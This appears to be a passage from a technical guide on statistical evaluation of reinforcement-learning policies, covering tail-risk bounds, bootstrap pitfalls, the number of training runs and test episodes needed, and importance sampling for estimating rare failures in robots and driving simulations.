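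Another option is to assume something about the tail. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) derives a bound for unbounded distributions whose extreme values become rare quickly enough, and *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) extends this approach to some heavy-tailed distributions by truncating extreme values in the estimate. These assumptions are reasonable for some kinds of measurement noise but hard to justify for a policy that usually works and occasionally does something completely different, since a test with none of those unusual episodes contains no information about them.

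A percentile, which doesn't measure severity, needs none of this.

### When the bootstrap fails

Many researchers compute confidence intervals with the bootstrap. They draw thousands of new lists from the observed returns, with replacement, and calculate the statistic on each list. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

This procedure can only draw returns that occurred in the test. If policy A completes 100 episodes without failing, every new list contains only 100s, and the interval for the lowest-quartile mean runs from 100 to 100. If A fails once, the interval runs from −32 to 100, which includes the true value of 56. The "95%" interval includes the true value only 63% of the time, and almost all the misses come from tests without failures.

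The usual 95% interval for a failure rate, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, shrinks to 0% ± 0 when a test has no failures. Clopper and Pearson's exact interval, which is based on the binomial distribution, still has an upper limit above zero in that case.

The bootstrap is also unsuitable for the minimum return. About 63% of the resampled lists contain the lowest observed return, and none contains a lower one, so the interval can't extend below the sample minimum even though the true minimum is almost certainly lower.

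The bootstrap works better when the tail contains many episodes and its average doesn't depend mainly on a few of them. In 1,000 episodes, A would fail about ten times, enough for the bootstrap to be a reasonable approximation. If the test repeats each level, the researcher should resample whole levels, because eight episodes on the same staircase are not independent evidence about terrain.

### Robot policies tested on few rollouts

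Tests on real robots usually have far fewer than 300 episodes. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that manipulation studies often run only 10 to 60 trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, runs ten episodes per task and puts the 95% margin of error on a single task at about ±30 percentage points for a success rate near 50% and ±19 points near 90%. It recommends at least 100 episodes for claims about individual tasks, which reduces the margins to ±10 and ±6 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) also arrives at about 100 real rollouts, which reduce the largest possible margin to ten points.

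*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* gives a slightly tighter bound than DKW from the same number of rollouts. Its bound also covers the whole distribution of returns, but it uses the exact value of ε for each sample size, which lowers ε from 0.194 to 0.189 with 40 rollouts at 95% confidence. The researchers tested five simulated manipulation policies after changing colours in each scene. For each policy, they computed 100 bounds on the return distribution from 40 rollouts each, and between 91% and 97% of the bounds held. The unadjusted distribution from 40 rollouts was too optimistic about half the time.

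They also tested a real robot that poured ice from a red cup. It succeeded in 38 of 50 rollouts with no other red object on the table and in 4 of 50 with one. The 95% lower limits on the success rate were 64% and 3.5%. Fifty rollouts per setting are enough to show that a second red object is a serious problem, but the failure rate could still be as high as 36% without one.

For a continuous score, 50 rollouts provide very little information about the worst quarter of returns. The DKW value of ε is 0.173, so the guarantee puts a weight of 0.173/0.25 = 69% on the lowest possible return. Even if every rollout scored 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the guaranteed lowest-quartile mean would be only 0.31.

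More rollouts may not help if the claim concerns new tasks or objects. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the limited number of tasks and the limited number of rollouts per task as separate sources of uncertainty. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* likewise notes that for unseen objects, the number of objects tested matters, not the number of rollouts. If a robot handles 20 randomly chosen objects without failure in 50 rollouts each, or 1,000 rollouts in total, it could still fail on up to 14% of objects (at 95% confidence).

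Simulation can replace some real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) computes intervals for a policy's mean performance from a few real rollouts and many simulated ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that pairing real and simulated trials can reduce the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when their results are highly correlated, but not when the correlation is near zero. A simulator that reproduces ordinary successes but not the rare failures would therefore be of little use for estimating tail performance.

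Even a very large test may measure only the mean. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses 10,000 rollouts per setting to certify a lower limit on a policy's average performance. Policy A could be certified for any average up to nearly 89. But if the certified measure is the failure rate, a limit on its average directly supports a tail claim.

### Comparing two fixed policies

Suppose two policies have failure rates of p₁ and p₂, and each runs n episodes. The standard error of the difference between their observed failure rates is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n). At 5% significance, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of tests to exceed this threshold (80% power), the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors higher. Solving for n gives

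$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For 2% and 1%, this is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099)/0.0001, or about 2,300 episodes for each policy.

| Failure rates | Episodes for each policy | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 40 and 20 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 | 47 and 24 |

The number of failures needed is almost the same each time, so the number of episodes needed is roughly inversely proportional to the failure rate. For success rates of 60% and 70%, the formula above gives 353 trials per policy. *Physical AI* gives 356, as does a common variant of the formula with a slightly different standard error.

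A much smaller test can easily make the worse policy look better. With 100 episodes per policy, the policy with the 2% failure rate fails fewer times than the better one in about 18% of tests, and the two tie in another 21%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites an example with 20 evaluations per policy, where success rates differed by 18 points but there was still more than a one-in-ten chance that the apparently worse policy was better.

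Researchers sometimes compute a separate interval for each policy and claim a difference only if the intervals don't overlap. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* compares two robot policies this way so that readers also learn how good each policy is. The method is valid but stricter than necessary. With a 97.5% one-sided limit for each policy, distinguishing a 2% rate from a 1% rate would take about 3,800 episodes per policy.

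Running both policies on the same levels with the same environment seeds can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. Suppose the better policy fails in 1% of the shared episodes, and the other fails in all of these and another 1%. Only the disagreements, where exactly one policy fails, help show which is better. If the policies were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and six out of six would favour the same policy with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3%. About 790 shared episodes give an 80% chance of at least six disagreements. The reduction is largest when, as here, the worse policy fails on every episode that the better one does, and there is none if their failures are unrelated.

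We can use the earlier standard errors to compare the lowest-quartile means of two policies. If the returns are normal and the true difference is half a standard deviation, detecting it takes about 63 episodes per policy using the overall means and about 128 using the lowest-quartile means.

An evaluator can also use a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Snyder and colleagues developed one called N-SCORE for comparing average scores between 0 and 1. The test starts with an evidence value of 1 and, after each pair of episodes, multiplies it by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check after every pair and stop at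 20 without increasing the error rate.

In simulations often used in reinforcement learning, N-SCORE distinguished policies trained with PPO and DDPG after 8 episodes each on HalfCheetah and 21 on Ant, but it needed 267 on a pole-balancing task. It never distinguished SAC from TD3 on that task because both got the maximum return in every episode. These results concern mean returns, and for policies A and B, the same test would eventually show correctly that A has the higher mean.

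To test a tail claim, the evaluator can score each episode 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each failure by A then at most doubles the evidence in favour of B, so at least five failures are needed for that evidence to reach 20. A fails in 1% of episodes, so five failures take 500 episodes on average.

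## How many training runs a claim about a method needs

Suppose a paper claims that a new training method produces policies with higher returns in their worst episodes. The researchers ran the method five times and tested each resulting policy for 200 episodes. Those 1,000 episodes are good evidence about the five policies. But anyone who uses the method will get a different policy from a new training run, and the paper has only five runs from which to estimate how much such policies vary.

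### Why extra episodes can't replace extra runs

Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ be the variance of the policies' true average returns across training runs, and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2$ the variance of returns across episodes of one policy. If researchers train R policies and test each for E episodes, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{R \times E}.$$

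Testing each policy for longer reduces only the part that comes from episodes.

Suppose the variance between runs is 300 and the variance between episodes within a run is 700. Differences between runs then make up 30% of the total variance, and the returns of two episodes from the same run have a correlation of 0.3. With five runs of 200 episodes, the variance of the average is 300/5 + 700/1000 = 60.7. If each of the 1,000 episodes had come from its own training run, the variance would be 1000/1000 = 1. The five runs therefore estimate the average return about as precisely as 1000/60.7 ≈ 16 independent episodes would.

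| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error | Equivalent independent episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 17.3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.6 | 14 |
| 5 | 200 | 7.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 50 | 4.0 | 64 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 | 270 |

If R training runs are each tested on E episodes, and the within-run correlation is ρ, the results are equivalent to RE/(1 + (E − 1)ρ) independent episodes. This number cannot exceed R/ρ. With five runs and ρ = 0.3, the limit is 16.7, however many test episodes are added.

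A researcher who treats the 1,000 returns as independent will compute a standard error of about 1 instead of 7.8. The remedy is to average each run's episodes into one value and compute the standard error from the five values, because their spread includes both kinds of variation. The study of robust Q-learning mentioned earlier did this with its ten runs of 100 episodes.

Training is usually much more expensive than testing, so some testing is still worthwhile. If one training run costs as much as c test episodes, the most precise average for a given budget comes from testing each policy for

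$$E = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}}$$

episodes. If c = 10,000 in the example, this is about 150 episodes per policy, and the rest of the budget should go to more training runs.

The same reasoning applies to a tail statistic computed separately for each policy, except that the episode part of the variance becomes the squared standard error of that statistic, divided by R. For normal returns, the episode part is about twice as large for the lowest-quartile mean as for the average, which hardly matters here. The episode part matters a lot more when failures are rare. If every run produced a policy like A, which returns −1000 in 1% of episodes and 100 in the rest, the lowest-quartile mean of one policy over 200 episodes would have a standard error of 31. Its variance would be about 960, three times the run variance in the example, so longer tests would help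 too.

### One hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

Few researchers train a method enough times to see how its returns are distributed across runs. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, 11 from Gymnasium and 48 from the DeepMind Control Suite. Each PPO run lasted ten million steps and each SAC run lasted one million.

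A run's performance here is its average return over all training episodes, not the return of the finished policy in a separate test. A run that learns late therefore scores lower than one that learns early, even if both end with equally good policies.

Some distributions of performance were roughly bell-shaped, some were skewed, and some were bimodal, with one group of runs near a low value and another near a high one. The researchers applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a sample could plausibly come from a normal distribution. Only about 32% of the results passed at the 5% level.

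On pendulum-swingup, where the policy must swing a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed, with performance around 0. On walker-stand, where a two-legged body must stand up, PPO's returns ranged from about 200 to 900 out of a possible 1,000.

To summarise the spread on a task, Tanaka and Mahmood propose the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs, divided by the range of possible scores:

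$$\text{min-max IPR-90} = \frac{q_{95} - q_{5}}{M - m}.$$

Here M and m are the highest and lowest possible scores, which are 1,000 and 0 for the Control Suite. These limits are hard to derive for the Gymnasium tasks, so the researchers used the highest and lowest returns in their experiments. If 30% of Control Suite runs score 0 and the rest score 900, the range is 90%. The researchers suggest 5% as a reasonable level because it was the largest range they found when they trained supervised models, such as image classifiers, 100 times each.

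The range helps compare how consistent methods are, but it has two weaknesses as a measure of bad runs. If only 4% of runs failed, the 5th percentile would be a successful run and the range could be close to zero. The range also grows when the best runs improve, even if the worst runs stay the same. The 5th percentile alone avoids this second problem.

A narrow range can also mean that all the runs are equally bad. Tanaka and Mahmood excluded 27 of the 48 Control Suite tasks from one comparison of ranges because, on each of them, at least one algorithm scored below 200 even at its 95th percentile. When they tested whether normalising the networks' internal values made PPO more consistent, they also reported the change in median performance. Normalisation narrowed PPO's range or raised its median on most tasks, but SAC's range mostly stayed the same or grew.

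### What a smaller study would have seen

If 30% of runs fail, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.7³ = 0.34 with three runs, 0.7⁵ = 0.17 with five and 0.7¹⁰ = 0.03 with ten. About a third of three-run studies of PPO on pendulum-swingup would therefore have missed the problem. Nine runs are needed for at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more failures.

Most five-run studies would have included a failed run, but few would have measured the failure rate well:

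| Failed runs out of five | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 4 or 5 | 3% |

If two methods both fail 30% of the time and each gets five runs, one will have fewer failures than the other in 73% of comparisons. In 30% of comparisons, the difference will be at least two failures. A result such as "one of five runs failed, compared with three of five for the baseline" is therefore not enough to show that the new method is more reliable.

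The zero-failure calculation for test episodes also applies to training runs. If all five runs succeed, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs that fail is 45%. If all ten succeed, it is 26%.

### Error bars and tolerance intervals

Most papers plot an average with an error bar, usually a standard error or a confidence interval. The error bar shows how precisely the researchers know the average, not how much the runs differ.

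Suppose 30% of runs score 0 and 70% score 100. The mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 46. With 100 runs, the standard error is 4.6, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 61 to 79. With 10,000 runs, the interval narrows to about 69 to 71, but 30% of runs still score 0 and no run scores within either interval.

The standard deviation doesn't shrink towards zero as runs accumulate, but it can still mislead. One standard deviation on either side of the mean covers 24 to 116, which leaves out every failed run and includes scores that no run reached. Tanaka and Mahmood found the same problem in the real pendulum-swingup results. They recommend plotting every run's learning curve and highlighting those at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of performance. A curve of the average would lie between the successful and failed runs, where no run's curve lay.

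Percentiles from a few runs are uncertain too. With five runs, NumPy's default rule calculates the 5th percentile as 80% of the lowest score plus 20% of the second lowest. Even with 100 runs, a 95% confidence interval for the 5th percentile extends from about the 2nd to the 11th lowest score.

A tolerance interval takes this uncertainty into account. It is a range that contains at least a chosen share of all the runs a method could produce, with a stated confidence. If we make no assumption about the shape of the distribution, the range from the lowest to the highest of n runs contains at least a share β of future runs with confidence

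$$1 - n\beta^{n-1} + (n-1)\beta^n.$$

It takes 46 training runs to be 95% confident that the range of their results contains at least 90% of future runs. With ten runs, that confidence is only 26%, and with five it is 8%. With five runs, we can be 95% confident only that the range contains at least about a third of future runs.

A claim about only the lowest scores needs fewer runs. The lowest of n scores is at or below the 25th percentile with probability 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which first exceeds 95% at 11 runs. So after 11 runs, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that at least three-quarters of future runs will score no lower than the worst one so far. Making the same claim about 90% of future runs takes 29 runs, and making it about 95% takes 59.

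Patterson and colleagues recommended tolerance intervals for reinforcement learning in 2024. Tanaka and Mahmood prefer the plain percentile range because it is easier to interpret. The choice matters little with their 100 runs, where a 95% tolerance interval for 90% of runs could extend from the 2nd to the 98th lowest score, and the percentile range extends from roughly the 5th to the 95th. With five or ten runs, a tolerance interval is better because the plain range greatly understates how much future runs could vary.

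### Power analysis in 2018

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer wrote *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) in response to a review by Henderson and colleagues, who had found that every deep reinforcement learning paper they examined used five runs or fewer.

One paper compared two sets of five training runs on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, as if they came from different algorithms. Both sets used the same program, an implementation of DDPG. One set still appeared better, and Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two means, gave p = 0.031, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the methods were the same.

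Another example compared two versions of DDPG that explored in different ways. With five runs each, the average returns were 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1. Colas and colleagues then calculated the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. If the true difference were as large as the observed one, 1,382 points, the test would miss it 51% of the time with five runs of each version and 19% with ten. These percentages are for a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one chosen direction. For the two-sided test that gave p = 0.1, they would be about 68% and 31%. With ten runs of each version, the difference was clear (p = 0.0037).

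The required number of runs depends on the standard deviation, which is hard to estimate from a small pilot study. In one of their calculations, a researcher who knew the correct standard deviation would choose 17 runs, but one relying on a five-run pilot could easily underestimate it enough to choose seven. They recommended at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the final study than the calculation calls for.

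All these figures concern average performance. A claim about bad runs usually needs more, because most of the runs provide little information about it.

### Testing a claimed improvement in the tail

A claim that a method produces fewer bad policies, as opposed to policies with fewer bad episodes, is about the worst quarter of runs.

With five training runs, the worst quarter is 1.25 runs. Its average is (x₁ + 0.25x₂)/1.25 = 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the lowest and second-lowest scores. A single unlucky run therefore gets 80% of the weight.

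For a claim about bad episodes, researchers can compute the lowest-quartile mean of each policy separately and compare these values between methods. Every run then contributes equally. Suppose two methods with five runs each give these lowest-quartile means:

| Method | Lowest-quartile means of the five policies | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 25, 30, 35, 38, 44 | 34.4 |
| New | 42, 48, 51, 55, 60 | 51.2 |

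A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. If the methods were identical, the labels "old" and "new" would be arbitrary, and all 252 ways of dividing the ten values into two groups of five would be equally likely. Only two of them give the new method an average of 51.2 or more: the actual division and the one that swaps 42 and 44. Another two give the old method a lead at least as large, so the two-sided p-value is 4/252 = 0.016.

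A two-sided permutation test doesn't require normal distributions, which suits the results of Tanaka and Mahmood. But its p-value has a lower limit that depends on the number of runs. With three runs per method, the six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so p can't be below 2/20 = 0.10, even if every run of the new method beats every run of the old one. The limit is 2/70 = 0.029 with four runs per method and 2/252 = 0.008 with five. A paper with three runs per method therefore can't reach the usual 5% level with this test on a single task.

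A low limit doesn't mean that the test will detect a real improvement. Suppose the old method fails in 30% of training runs and the new one never fails. If a run's score is simply success or failure, the permutation test is the same as Fisher's exact test, and we can calculate its power:

| Runs per method | Failures of the old method needed for p < 0.05 | Chance of that many |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3% |
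| 10 | 5 | 15% |
| 21 | 5 | 80% |

Five runs per method would almost never be enough to show this improvement, even though the improvement would matter a great deal to users. Smaller improvements need even more runs. Large differences across all runs are easier to detect. On five Atari games, for example, Tanaka and Mahmood found that the average 5th percentile of Rainbow's runs (49% of the score range) was well above the 95th percentile of DQN's (28%).

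#### Resampling whole runs

Researchers who want an interval as well as a p-value often use the bootstrap. As with repeated levels, they should resample whole training runs, keeping each run's episodes together. In the first example of this section, resampling the 1,000 pooled episodes individually would give an interval almost eight times too narrow.

Even with whole runs, the bootstrap is unreliable when there are only a few. Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of a single algorithm and repeatedly compared two random groups of them. The bootstrap should have shown a difference in 5% of comparisons, but with small groups it showed one in about 10%. They advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs. For the worst quarter of runs, the bootstrap also has the problem described earlier for the minimum, that no resampled average can fall below the worst run in the study.

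#### Several tasks or several values of α

Testing two methods on 12 tasks by CVaR at 25%, 10% and 5% requires 36 comparisons. At a significance level of 0.05, about two of these would be significant on average even if the methods were identical. Colas and colleagues recommend considering the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Each p-value would then have to be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014.

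With five runs per method, the smallest p-value a permutation test can produce is 2/252 = 0.0079. This is above the required threshold, so no task could pass. Five runs are enough for at most six comparisons. Seven runs per method lower the smallest possible p-value to 2/3432 = 0.0006.

Researchers can avoid most of this burden by choosing one value of α in advance and testing the average improvement over all the tasks. To do this, they shuffle the method labels within each task and recompute the average each time. With three runs per method on 12 tasks, there are 20¹² ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can be very small even though no single task could give a p-value below 5%. A significant result supports a claim about these tasks as a group, not about any one of them.

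### Absolute Policy Optimization

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute Policy Optimization*, claim substantial improvements in worst-case performance. Their method (APO) aims to raise a lower bound on returns,

$$\mathcal{B}_k = \mathcal{J} - k\mathcal{V},$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the mean return and $\mathcal{V}$ its variance. At least a share $1 - 1/(k^2\mathcal{V} + 1)$ of episodes return $\mathcal{B}_k$ or more, whatever the distribution.

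This bound can be far below any return that occurs. With k = 7, the value used in the experiments, the bound for the uneven breakfast robot is 85 − 7 × 225 = −1,490, although the robot never returns less than 70. As with the lower confidence bound in *Beyond Expected Return*, raising this bound can favour a consistent policy over one that is never worse.

Zhao and colleagues prove that an ideal update never lowers the bound. The program they ran replaces some maxima with averages and treats some computed quantities as adjustable settings. The proof therefore doesn't strictly apply to it, so the claim about worst-case performance has to rest on the experiments.

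They compared APO with PPO, TRPO and A2C on 62 Atari games and 12 tasks from GUARD, a set of simulated robot tasks. For each algorithm, they counted the tasks on which it had the best score:

| Measure, near the end of training | APO | PPO | TRPO | A2C | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, Atari | 29 | 17 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Worst reward, Atari | 27 | 20 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean reward, GUARD | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
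| Worst reward, GUARD | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Counting the games each algorithm wins follows *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which compared three algorithms on 49 Atari games with three runs each. Which algorithm won the most games in that comparison depended on the measure. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 by average reward over all of training, but ACER won 28 and PPO 19 by reward over the last 100 episodes.

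A count of wins doesn't show how large the differences are, because a win by one point counts as much as a win by a thousand. The paper doesn't state how many training runs these counts are based on, and mentions five seeds only when comparing how much computation the algorithms use. The table also has no uncertainty intervals, and even if two algorithms were identical on a game, one would still win by chance.

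We can at least treat each game as one observation. On Atari, APO or PPO had the highest worst reward on 47 games, and APO won 27 of them. If the two were equally likely to win each game, a split at least this uneven would occur about 38% of the time. Over all of training, the split was 26 to 24. The GUARD results are stronger. If all four algorithms were equally good, one chosen in advance would win nine or more of the 12 tasks less than 0.1% of the time. But many of these tasks share a robot or a goal, so they are not fully independent.

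The worst rewards also come from training episodes, when the policy was still changing and exploring. Each training epoch contained 30,000 steps, and each episode lasted at most 1,000. An algorithm whose episodes ended early would therefore have more episodes per epoch, and probably a lower minimum for that reason alone.

These counts show no loss in mean return with APO. But its lead over PPO on Atari is smaller for the worst reward (seven games) than for the mean (12 games), and on GUARD the counts are nearly the same for both measures. These results could mean only that APO learns better overall. Showing that it specifically improves the tail would require returns from test episodes of finished policies, for a stated number of runs.

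### A tail comparison with 100 runs

Tanaka and Mahmood's own comparison of TD-MPC with its successor, TD-MPC2, is much better documented. Both algorithms learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. The researchers trained each 100 times on 48 Control Suite tasks, for 500,000 steps per run. These are the average scores over the tasks during the last 100,000 steps, or about 100 episodes per run, as percentages of the maximum:

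| Statistic across runs | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 53.0 | 54.0 |
| Median | 48.6 | 50.2 |
| Mean | 48.1 | 48.7 |
| 5th percentile | 41.6 | 38.7 |

TD-MPC2 is better by the first three statistics, but TD-MPC's bad runs score 2.9 points higher. Someone who can train only once might prefer TD-MPC for that reason, even though its mean is 0.6 points lower. A paper that reported only means or medians would have recommended TD-MPC2.

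The table gives no interval for the 2.9-point difference, so we can't tell how reliable it is. If the 5th percentile on each task had a standard error of 5 points, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be 5√2/√48 ≈ 1.0, and the result would be clear. But on a task where about 5% of runs fail, the 5th percentile can fall on a failed run in one sample and a successful run in another. If the standard error were 20 points per task, the standard error of the difference would be 4.1, and chance could explain the 2.9 points. The data are public, so anyone can compute the interval by resampling whole runs within each task.

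Because each score averages about 100 episodes, this result concerns bad training runs, not bad episodes.

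## Finding and estimating failures too rare to sample

Evaluators need about 100,000 episodes to see ten failures from a policy that fails once in 10,000. Even if they see no failures, they need about 30,000 episodes to show, by the rule of three, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Running that many is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a robot arm. Evaluators can avoid most of these episodes by choosing situations where they expect failures instead of drawing situations at random.

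Evaluators may want to find a rare failure so that engineers can study it, or to estimate how often failures occur. Finding a failure proves that it can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

### Why a search doesn't give a failure rate

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in simulations where another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, and added errors to that vehicle's perceived position. With errors drawn at random from a noise model, no collision occurred in 2,000 simulations.

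The next two tests used search methods. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the errors, and 94.6% of its 300 test simulations ended in a collision. Diffusion-based failure sampling generates many sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains its generator on those. It caused nine collisions in 300 simulations.

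The 94.6% and 3% figures measure how good the searches are at causing collisions, not the truck's failure rate. A better search would raise both figures without making the truck any more dangerous. Based on the 2,000 random simulations, the truck's failure rate is below 0.15% with 95% confidence, under the same noise model.

The number of failures found can also mislead, because many may be copies of one another. Adaptive stress testing tended to repeat a single pattern. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a review, describes a set of 52 driving scenarios, only four of which were distinct. The other 48 differed only in objects that did not affect the car's decisions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that searches for individual failures usually cover a limited part of the failure space.

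### Importance sampling, step by step

Importance sampling lets an evaluator oversample dangerous situations and still get an unbiased failure rate. Let x be the starting conditions of an episode, P(x) their probability in the test distribution, and Q(x) the probability with which the evaluator actually draws them. The procedure is:

1. Choose a Q that makes dangerous conditions more common.
2. Draw n starting conditions from Q and run one episode from each.
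3. Give each failure the weight P(x)/Q(x), and each success the value 0.
4. Add up the weights and divide by n.

As a formula, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}_i]\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}.$$

A condition that the evaluator draws 500 times too often gets a weight of 1/500, so the two effects cancel on average.

Suppose a walking robot falls in 1 of 10,000 episodes, always on wet floors. Wet floors make up 0.1% of episodes, so the robot must fall on 10% of them. The evaluator runs 200 episodes, half on wet floors and half on dry ones, and keeps the usual mix of conditions within each group:

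| Floor | P | Q | Weight | Episodes | Expected falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 100 | 10 |
| Dry | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 100 | 0 |

With ten falls, the estimate is 10 × 0.002/200 = 0.0001, which is the true rate. Its standard error is about 0.00003. Plain testing would need about 105,000 episodes to reach the same standard error.

### One unexpected failure

Now suppose the robot also falls once on a dry floor. That fall has a weight of 1.998, so it adds 1.998/200 ≈ 0.01 to the estimate and raises it about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0101.

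The formula is still unbiased, so the average over all tests is right, but almost every test underestimates the failure rate. Suppose dry floors do cause a fall in 1 of 10,000 episodes, so that the total failure rate is about 0.0002. About 99% of such tests will include no fall on a dry floor and will give about 0.0001 on average, half the true rate. The remaining 1% will give about 0.01, fifty times the true rate.

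The small standard error therefore depends on knowing beforehand that dry floors are safe. Without that knowledge, 100 dry episodes with no falls only establish that the failure rate on dry floors is below about 3%. A plain test of 200 episodes with no falls would give an upper limit of 1.5%, so it is more informative about failures of an unknown kind.

Leaving dry floors out altogether is worse. If all 200 episodes took place on wet floors, the estimate would still be about 0.0001 even if the robot fell on half of all dry floors. Importance sampling is unbiased only if Q gives some probability to every condition that can lead to a failure.

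A tiny probability under Q is enough for the proof but too small for a useful test. If the evaluator draws some dry floors 1,000 times less often than they occur, a single fall on one of them adds 1000/200 = 5 to the estimate, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes how a poorly matched Q makes the weights very uneven and the estimates inaccurate.

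The usual remedy is defensive sampling, which *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies to tests of language models. The evaluator draws a share λ of the episodes from P and the rest from the more dangerous distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, so drawing a tenth of the episodes from P limits every weight to 10. This keeps a single unexpected failure from producing an absurd estimate, although such a failure may still not occur in the test.

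### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

In the example, the evaluator knew which conditions were dangerous. Usually the evaluator has to learn this, and a policy that hardly ever fails provides very few failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore used data already collected from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. Their simulated humanoid fell much more often during training than at the end.

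They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The network also received the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so it could learn to distinguish hard starting conditions from a weak agent. They left out records from the beginning of training, when the agents failed very often.

They tested the predictor on two tasks. In one, the humanoid started each episode in a randomly chosen pose and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. In the other, an agent drove a simulated racing car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. Here the starting condition was the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers.

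To find a failure, the program drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, and the agent ran only on the one with the highest predicted risk. The program repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, the researchers used the predictor to choose Q for importance sampling. They counted how many episodes it took to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% reliability. The search figures are medians over five agents:

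| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, plain testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Saving | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| To estimate the rate, plain testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Saving | 14-fold | 34-fold |

The 3,100-fold saving applies to finding one failure. The saving was much smaller for estimating the failure rate, because an estimate has to represent every kind of failure, while a search needs only one failure of any kind. The search also saved less in time. Including the time to train the predictor, it was 27 times faster than plain testing on driving and 61 times faster on the humanoid.

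For the estimate, it may seem natural to draw conditions in proportion to P(x) times the predicted risk f(x). But chance also affects each episode, so the agent will sometimes fail from a condition with a low predicted risk, and that failure would have a very large weight. Uesato and colleagues proved that the most precise choice is

$$Q(x) \propto P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

if f is accurate. A condition with a 1% risk is then oversampled ten times as much as one with a 0.01% risk, not a hundred times. The program draws conditions from P and keeps each one with probability √f(x). Rejecting a condition costs almost nothing because the agent doesn't have to run.

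The method assumes that earlier agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. The predictor only has to get the relative risks right, so Q stays the same even if every predicted risk is ten times too high. But if the final agent has a new kind of failure, the predictor may rate the conditions that cause it as safe. The test will then rarely include them, and the estimate will usually be too low, as with the falls on dry floors. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient when the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

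They give some reasons why this didn't happen in their experiments. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, and they designed the humanoid's predictor to assign higher risk to unfamiliar poses. They also checked the estimates against five million plain episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, more than most evaluators could run. As a safeguard, they suggest running a plain test alongside the guided one and using the plain test's result if it finds at least several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as the plain test alone, but it can't help with a new kind of failure that is too rare for the plain test to find.

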